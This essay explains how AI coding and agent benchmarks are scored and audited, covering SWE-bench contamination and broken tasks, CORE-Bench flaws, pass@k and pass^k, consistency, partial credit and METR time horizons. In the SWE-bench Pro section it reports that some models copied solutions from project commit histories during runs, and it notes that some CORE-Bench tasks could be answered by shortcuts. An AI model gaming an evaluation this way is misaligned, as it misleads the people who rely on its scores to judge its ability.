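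Developers can look for memorised answers in the patches themselves. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on Anthropic's checks, describes a system in which Claude compares each patch with the original fix and scores it from 0 to 1 for memorisation. But a close match is weak evidence when the fixes are this short, because two competent programmers changing the same five lines may well write nearly the same code.

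Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches from mid-2024 to late-2025 agents. An effective ceiling accounts for tests that are too strict, but not for passing patches that maintainers would reject.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In July 2026 it retracted that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents with access to the code and tests, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so these figures exclude any broken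 tasks it missed.

Pro's ceiling is roughly 75% to 77%, rather than 70%, because some of the broken tasks are too lenient. Their tests miss part of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass. The human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Only the remaining broken tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, lower the ceiling, because they have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, and the upper end of that range is close to this estimate.

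Models have also scored above that ceiling. The best pass rate had reached 80.3% by the time of OpenAI's audit, and Morph has since listed a developer-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But agents can also look up answers during a run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes included with the code. According to Morph, Scale AI released a checked second version of Pro with 642 public tasks in September.

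### CORE-Bench after its scores saturated

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, object to the habit of replacing a benchmark as soon as its scores level off. Their case study is CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The agent has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output, with only the paper's README file as a guide. The benchmark's 45 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

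Early agents often got stuck on conflicting software versions and never reached the later steps, so nobody noticed the flaws in those steps. Then the security researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent that scored near the maximum after he manually corrected a few grading errors. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to flag suspicious cases in agents' logs and checked them by hand.

They found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had faulty grading, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had an answer key that gave the lowest value on a graph when the question asked for the highest. They also found 20 tasks that an agent could answer without reproducing the paper. One asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Four tasks had both kinds of problem, so 31 of the 45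 were flawed. The errors had lowered scores and the shortcuts had raised them, so the original pass rate could have been too high or too low.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks from CORE-Bench, repaired 15 and added ten. The result, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks and is just as saturated. The best agent scored 100%, and several others missed only one task. On a separate suite of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, 12 agents scored between 84% and 100%. But suites this small can't separate good agents very well. On the 19-task suite, a perfect score has a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to 83%.

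Other differences between the agents remained easy to measure. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and 51.3% with an open-source scaffold called CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 got the perfect score with CORE-Agent, so the scaffold isn't bad for every model.

Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues tried three scaffolds, and Opus 4.5 solved every task with at least one of them, as did GPT-5.4. So the tasks that Opus 4.5 failed with a given scaffold were still within its ability. Some of the disagreement between scaffolds may be due to chance, because these comparisons used a single run per task.

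Of 56 failures in the logs, 18 came from calculating or reporting the wrong quantity and 14 from running out of time during a string of unsuccessful repairs. Agents that diagnosed a problem in the paper's code and fixed it directly succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. In repeated runs, five agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

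To find out whether such agents help people, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment. Five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers in machine learning and social science, in 50 sessions of up to three hours. They used GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI in half the sessions and no generative AI in the other half. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long, a statistically significant difference. The true speedup is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did.

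The participants knew which condition they were in and had a stake in the study. All the papers had code that looked likely to run in under 45 minutes. No one independently verified the reproduced results, so the experiment measured speed and not correctness. Session length may understate how much human effort the agent saved, because in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions the agent did everything itself after the participant started it.

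## Repeated attempts, consistency and partial credit

An agent that fails a task on one run may pass it on the next. Users who can recognise correct work can run the agent several times and keep the attempt that works. Inconsistent results are a problem when users can't check them, because the agent may fail today at a job it did well yesterday. Researchers use a different measure for each situation.

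Let p be an agent's success probability on a task, and suppose its runs are independent. The chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, which leads to two formulas:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k (at least one of k runs succeeds)

pass^k = p^k (all k runs succeed)

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary pass rate, often written pass@1. Increasing k can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

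The standard way of estimating pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which credits the measure itself to Kulal and colleagues (2019). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for its benchmark of simulated customer service, where an agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time.

Putting an observed pass rate into the formulas gives biased estimates, so evaluators make more than k runs and count combinations. If c of n runs succeed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates for one task are

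pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, four runs with two successes contain six possible pairs. Five pairs include at least one success and one consists of two successes, so pass@2 is 83% and pass^2 is 17%. Substituting the 50% success rate directly into the first two formulas would have given 75% and 25%.

### Two agents with the same pass rate

Suppose two agents both average 60%. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of passing each task, while the steady agent always passes the same 60% of tasks and never passes the rest.

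| Runs per task | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Steady agent, pass@k | Steady agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 8% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.6% | 60% | 60% |

The erratic agent solves almost every task when it has five attempts and a reliable checker. One trial per task is enough to measure what the steady agent can do.

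Real agents fall between the two. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. The higher figure means that it was much more dependable on some tasks than on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule: when success probabilities vary, pass^k is at least as high as the average probability raised to the power k. (The two names are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the 25% as pass@8, which is impossible, since pass@8 can't be lower than pass@1.)

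METR found a similar mixture in GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon. The model always passed about a third of the tasks, never passed another third, and sometimes passed the rest. With six runs per task, that gives a pass@6 of about 67% and a pass^6 of about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have a pass@6 of about 98% and a pass^6 of about 2%.

"Always" here means every time in only a handful of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all six of six attempts more than half the time, so agents may still occasionally fail some of the tasks in METR's top third.

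### Searching with a checker

Repeated attempts made a large difference even for early coding models. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. For three of the problems, they reported Codex's chance of success in a single attempt as 90%, 17% and 0.5%. The chance of solving the hardest at least once in 100 attempts is about 39%.

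These figures apply only if something can pick out the right answer. In another experiment, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems on one attempt. It solved 77.5% when the benchmark's own tests selected the best of 100 attempts, but 44.5% when Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt the model gave the highest average probability per token (roughly, per word fragment). Most of the gain therefore depended on having the tests.

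*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem with far more attempts. On a sample of competition mathematics problems, the share that a small Llama model solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when the answer had to be chosen by majority vote or another model's ratings, the success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Correct answers to the hardest problems were too rare for either method to select.

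Repeated attempts suit coding because software tests can help identify which attempts are correct. In 2024, Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with small repairs. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. With five attempts per task, it solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same scaffold and one attempt per task, solved 26.7% for $51.

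The tests still have to be good, because each extra attempt is another chance to produce a wrong patch that happens to pass. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of passing patches suggests that this is a serious problem. Errors in an answer key can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. A larger Llama model never reached 100% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, however many attempts it made, because the recorded answer to one problem was incorrect.

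### Why extra attempts help less and less

DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. If it had had a 15.9% chance on every task, five attempts would have solved 58% of them. Many of the tasks must therefore have had success probabilities far below the average.

Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of extra attempts often followed a power law, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain why. On any single task, each extra attempt multiplies the chance of having failed so far by the same factor, 1 − p, so that chance should fall exponentially. Averaged over many tasks, the shortfall follows a different curve:

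−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 100%, the left-hand side is roughly the share of tasks still unsolved. Every tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by the same number. If b is 1, it falls to a tenth. If b is 0.3, it only halves.

The difference comes from the tasks with the lowest success probabilities. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1 / (k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every task instead had a 50% chance of success, the average unsolved share would drop below 0.1% after ten attempts. In the evenly spread suite, the easy tasks are solved quickly, and most of the tasks left after k attempts have a success probability of around 1/k or less.

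Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears for large k only if the density of tasks with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. They also checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems from the earlier study, where success on each problem followed the exponential curve and the average followed the power law. They did not test it on SWE-bench Lite, though a tail of very hard tasks would produce a slow climb like the one seen there.

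The result also means that researchers can use the first few hundred attempts to predict what thousands more would achieve. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of single-attempt success rates and used it to predict the exponent. In simulated data, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from extending the average curve directly. Such forecasts don't help with tasks the model has no chance of solving. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, which had little training on code, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

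### Consistency since 2024

Agents have become far more accurate since GPT-4o's results on τ-bench, but it's less clear that they have become more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of the 165 questions in the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and work with files, and on each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known errors.

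Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but an overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The score combines an agent's consistency, how well it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence predicts success.

The part that bears most directly on repeated attempts is outcome consistency, the average over tasks of

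(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The steady agent above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.04. Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to approach a task.

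This does not mean that agents have failed to become more dependable. Outcome consistency gives full marks for failing every time, so an agent that improves from a 10% chance to a 50% chance on every task drops from 0.64 to 0. Expanding the formula gives an exact relation with pass^2:

pass^2 = pass rate − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

If outcome consistency stays the same while the pass rate rises by 20 points, pass^2 also rises by 20 points. The newer agents can therefore complete many more tasks twice in a row than the older ones, even though the gap between their rates of succeeding once and succeeding twice hasn't shrunk.

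That gap matters most when nobody reviews the work, because a programmer who reads every patch can discard the bad ones. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. An agent that could identify its likely failures could hand those tasks to a person, but the evidence that agents can do this is mixed. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better, but their ability to identify which tasks they have failed generally improved on τ-bench and not on GAIA.

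A smaller study of agents that reproduce scientific results found a closer link between accuracy and consistency. Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each on CORE-Bench. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent in its outcomes and its use of text. However, high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. An agent with a 93% pass rate, the average in that study, must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.74 however its failures are spread. Older agents had lower pass rates, which left far more room for inconsistency. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reports that a GPT-4o agent passed 22.2% of the hard tasks on one run and only 8.9% on all three.

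None of these studies measures consistency on software repair, and ordinary SWE-bench results seldom show it either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that papers too often base pass@1 on a single run and rarely state how many runs they used. Anthropic's 25 runs per task on SWE-bench Verified would be enough to calculate pass^k for any practical k.

Developers could also use such data to check whether an update made an agent more dependable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds, then applies a paired test to the tasks that gained or lost that status. This test can show a difference between two versions with the same pass rate.

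Settings that help one measure can hurt the other. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly a language model chooses words. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. But that variety is a drawback when every run has to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied between runs.

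### Credit for unfinished work

Most coding benchmarks grade each run as a pass or a fail. This is called binary scoring. Partial scoring gives each run a grade s between 0 and 1 for how much of the task the agent completed. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the two scores for N tasks as

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that completes half of every task has a partial-credit score of 50 and a binary score of 0. An agent that finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the others scores 50 on both.

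The choice between binary and partial scoring makes a large difference on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long professional workflows in desktop software. It has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). A June 2026 score of 20.6% used binary scoring. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for the model of that name, using partial scoring. The two scores can't be compared, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a huge advance in three months.

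*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both kinds of score for the same models:

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5 | 48.4 | 37% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2 | 53.3 | 41% |

Changing the scoring rule adds about 30 points to each model's score for the same work. The last column is calculated from the other two. Each model earned more than a third of the available credit on the tasks it didn't finish.

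The set of tasks can also differ. *RSIAgent* used an August release and scored its agents on an 82-task offline subset. A safer comparison for Astra is with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model for which OpenAI reported 65.7% in the same evaluation. Astra scored about seven points higher and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with Sol's 75.

A partial-credit score depends on how the benchmark's designers divide up the marks. If opening the right files earns a third of them, an agent can score 33% without doing anything useful. Awarding marks for each test passed would work especially badly on SWE-bench, because many of its tests check that existing features still work, and a patch that changed nothing would pass all of those.

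Graded results may still need a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) grades each run and sets the pass mark at 0.75. Raising it to 0.80 hardly changed the ranking of models by pass^3, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Raising it to 0.90 reduced the correlation to 0.74, which means that about one pair of models in eight swapped places.

### Sudden jumps in binary scores

Binary scoring can make steady improvement look abrupt. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and an agent has the same independent probability of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is that per-step probability raised to the 20th power.

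| Chance of getting each step right (average partial score) | Chance of completing the task (average binary score) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

An evaluator who saw only the second column would report almost no ability at first and then a rapid breakthrough. The first column shows that the agent could already complete most of the steps. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so their steps aren't independent, but long tasks with many ways to fail will tend to show the same pattern.

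The choice of score was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in smaller language models and then appeared suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. In arithmetic, for instance, the share of completely correct answers rose sharply with model size, while a measure of how close the answers were to correct improved smoothly.

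Not every jump disappears with a smoother score. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance level until a model's training loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a threshold, and then improved, even on continuous measures. When the underlying skill improves gradually, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 82% is still a real and sudden change in usefulness for someone who needs the whole task done. A smooth measure is more useful for predicting such a change, provided that researchers choose it before the jump happens.

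The most informative data for research on long-term trends are success probabilities for individual tasks, estimated from many runs under a fixed scoring rule. They show progress before the headline score changes noticeably. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 0.1% to 1%, its pass@1 gains less than one point, but its pass@100 rises from about 10% to 63%.

Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities can also reveal regular trends. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, cited by Brown and colleagues, found that the average log pass rate on coding problems followed a power law in training compute. This method works poorly on the hardest tasks. An agent with a 0.1% chance of success will fail all of 200 runs about 82% of the time, which gives a measured pass rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Leaving such tasks out removes the part of the suite where the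 next improvements would appear. Partial credit can show progress on them with fewer runs, if it is given for steps that the finished work needs.

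## How time horizons turn small score gains into doublings

Opus 4.6's time horizon is almost two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's, although the two models barely differ on SWE-bench Verified. This is partly because METR's method converts equal gains in success rate into equal multiples of task length in minutes. An agent that improves steadily on METR's tasks therefore has a time horizon that keeps doubling.

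### From timed attempts to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single-step tasks taking up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. These were short enough for early models like GPT-2 to pass some. Another 97 ranged from one minute to 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent fixes a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and in a 56-minute task it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. The other seven were machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

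Kwa and colleagues based the human times on more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. They counted only successful attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early and moving on. This probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people often failed more than half of their attempts at those tasks, and the time spent on failed attempts is left out.

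Some tasks have graded scores, which Kwa and colleagues converted into passes and fails by setting the pass mark at human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark was the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and the slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's passes and failures. Similar tasks form families, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the fit.

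Unlike item response theory, METR's method measures a task's difficulty directly by how long humans take to complete it. An agent's time horizon therefore doesn't depend on how other agents performed, and it is expressed in minutes instead of abstract units.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the log-odds are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

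### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's older suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds fall by 1.39 over those doublings, so the slope is

β = 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

The table shows the success rates this curve predicts, and what they would be if the horizon doubled and the slope stayed the same.

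| Human time of task | Horizon of 289 minutes | Horizon of 578 minutes | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 98% | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 85% | 89% | 4 |
| 1 hour | 71% | 79% | 8 |
| 4 hours | 53% | 63% | 10 |
| 16 hours | 33% | 43% | 10 |

Doubling the horizon adds 0.41 to the log-odds of success on every task. A 50% chance of success rises to 60%, and a 90% chance rises to 93%. A gain of ten percentage points on tasks of about five hours is therefore enough to raise a five-hour horizon to ten hours.

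A flatter curve makes the horizon more sensitive to small improvements. If an agent's log-odds improve by δ on every task, its horizon grows by a factor of 2^(δ/β), where β is the slope. With Opus 4.5's slope, an improvement of one log-odds unit would multiply the horizon by 5.5. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies steeper slopes of 0.54 to 0.69. For those models, the same improvement would multiply the horizon by only 2.7 to 3.6.

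Time horizons have no upper limit. As Kwa and colleagues point out, an AI with at least a 50% success rate on every task human experts can do would have an infinite 50% horizon, even though it could still fail almost half the time.

### Six points per doubling

Lewis compared the models' horizons with their raw scores on METR's suite and found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six points. He also found that a graph of raw scores over time looks much like METR's graph of horizons on a logarithmic scale.

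The six-point figure follows largely from the range of task lengths in the suite. The current tasks run from about one second to just under 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. Suppose the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, and an agent passed nearly all the shortest ones and almost none of the longest. Doubling its horizon would shift its success curve by one doubling out of 17 and raise its score by about six points. On a suite that ran from one minute to 16 hours, or about ten doublings, the same change would add about ten points.

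Most tasks on SWE-bench Verified are of similar length, so a doubling in the length of task an agent can do could add between 1 and 31 points. The conversion between points and doublings is steadier on METR's suite because its tasks are spread over a wide range of lengths, but it is still approximate. Lewis found a bend at a score of about 25%, where the single-step tasks give way to longer ones, and a doubling adds fewer points once an agent begins to pass the longest tasks.

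The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, which is 1.3 doublings. At six points per doubling, that is a gain of about eight points in raw score, which would look respectable but not extraordinary on an ordinary benchmark.

The horizon is still more than a relabelled score. METR's fit doesn't use the models' release dates, so the method doesn't force horizons to grow exponentially over time. If raw scores had risen more and more slowly, the doublings would have come further and further apart. We still need to explain why success falls off with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so that fairly regular gains in score go with repeated doublings in task length.

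### Compounding errors

A long task may be hard mainly because it contains many steps, any of which can go wrong. If each step independently succeeds with probability p and the agent can't recover from mistakes, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no errors | Steps with an 80% chance of no errors |
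|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but makes the achievable task about ten times as long. When errors are this rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If an agent's error rate per step halves at regular intervals, its score on single steps rises less each time, while the length of task it can complete keeps doubling. The log-odds of success on a single step rise by about 0.7 with each halving, so progress is steady on that scale too.

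This explains how small gains can have large effects on long tasks, but not why error rates would keep halving at a regular pace.

### An experiment with running totals

Sinha and colleagues tested how real models behave over many steps by giving them a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Its failures came from carrying out the steps, because the task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

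The first test used seven open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. The larger models went much longer without an error than the smaller ones, although they all started from nearly the same accuracy.

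Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they corrected every answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the text itself caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but did worse after one with errors.

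Mistakes therefore made further mistakes more likely, which breaks the formula's assumption that each step is independent. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Another test measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the accuracy per step that each result implies under the compounding formula.

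| Model | Steps completed at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their implied single-step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the implied accuracies are right, an evaluator testing only single steps would need roughly 14,000 questions to reliably tell GPT-5 from Claude 4 Sonnet.

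A running total is very different from the tasks METR calls long. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The additions in a running total could also be shared among many people, and a coding agent could write a short program to do them all. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

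The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes, which seems to account for some of the growth in horizons. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, compared with two of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. An agent that notices and fixes its errors can complete longer tasks even if it makes just as many errors at each step.

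### A constant failure rate per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding directly to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Every additional h minutes of task length halves the chance of success, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life.

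The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work one day at a time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the slope, while Ord's has only the horizon. Ord drew his curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's overall, with a better match for some agents and a worse one for others. He did not run a formal statistical comparison but called for one.

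Because a single number sets the whole curve in Ord's model, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Opus 4.5, his model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

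| Success rate required | Longest task for Opus 4.5, METR's curve | Longest task for Opus 4.5, Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 25% | 32 hours | 10 hours |

The two curves agree at 50% by construction but differ widely elsewhere. Someone who needs a 90% success rate could delegate 45-minute tasks if Ord's model is right, but only tasks of a few minutes if METR's curve is.

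### Why 27 minutes and not 93

Some of the gap is probably noise, because METR estimates each agent's slope separately from a limited number of tasks, and a small change in slope moves the 80% horizon a lot. The choice of suite also matters. According to Lewis, the 80% horizon rose by 40% from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over an hour, so Opus 4.5's must be around 45 minutes on the current suite. That is closer to Ord's prediction than 27 minutes is, but still only half the predicted value.

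Noise seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the earlier models differed from Ord's prediction in the same direction. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Ord's prediction was about three times. But all the models attempted the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of tasks could have affected all their results.

Variation in difficulty would produce a lasting gap, as Ord notes. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, so an agent may fail often on one task and rarely on another of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 minutes on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate would fall to 80% for tasks of 29 minutes and to 50% for tasks of about three and a half hours, a ratio of 0.14. The failure rate is constant throughout each task, but the average does not follow Ord's curve, because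 the hard tasks shorten the 80% horizon while the easy ones keep the 50% horizon long.

In METR's results, tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 current tasks. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, about 60% of the sets of runs by one agent at one task should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

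GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run on about two-thirds of the tasks close to its horizon, so its success depended much more on the task than on luck during the run. This is a problem for the simplest version of the compounding explanation, in which random slips decide whether an agent succeeds. Compounding could still occur within each task, but the failure rate would have to differ greatly between tasks.

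Failures on very short tasks can also distort the slope of the fitted curve. Lewis reports that changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes would lower its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The curve would become steeper, which would raise the 80% horizon but make it cross 50% at a shorter task length.

People don't fail at a constant rate either. In METR's timed attempts, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord's model would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. He suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He adds that combining people of different ability would flatten the curve, as combining tasks of different difficulty would.

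### Whether human time exaggerates the gains

Lewis proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on how agents fail. In his account, the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task:

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

An adult who knows the multiplication tables can answer 7 × 8 at once, while a child may have to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a doctoral exam question that a mathematics student could finish in an afternoon. Despite the large difference in time, Lewis doubts that many people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. If he is right, each equal step in the difficulty an agent can handle multiplies its time horizon by the same factor, and the exponential curve comes from how human time relates to difficulty.

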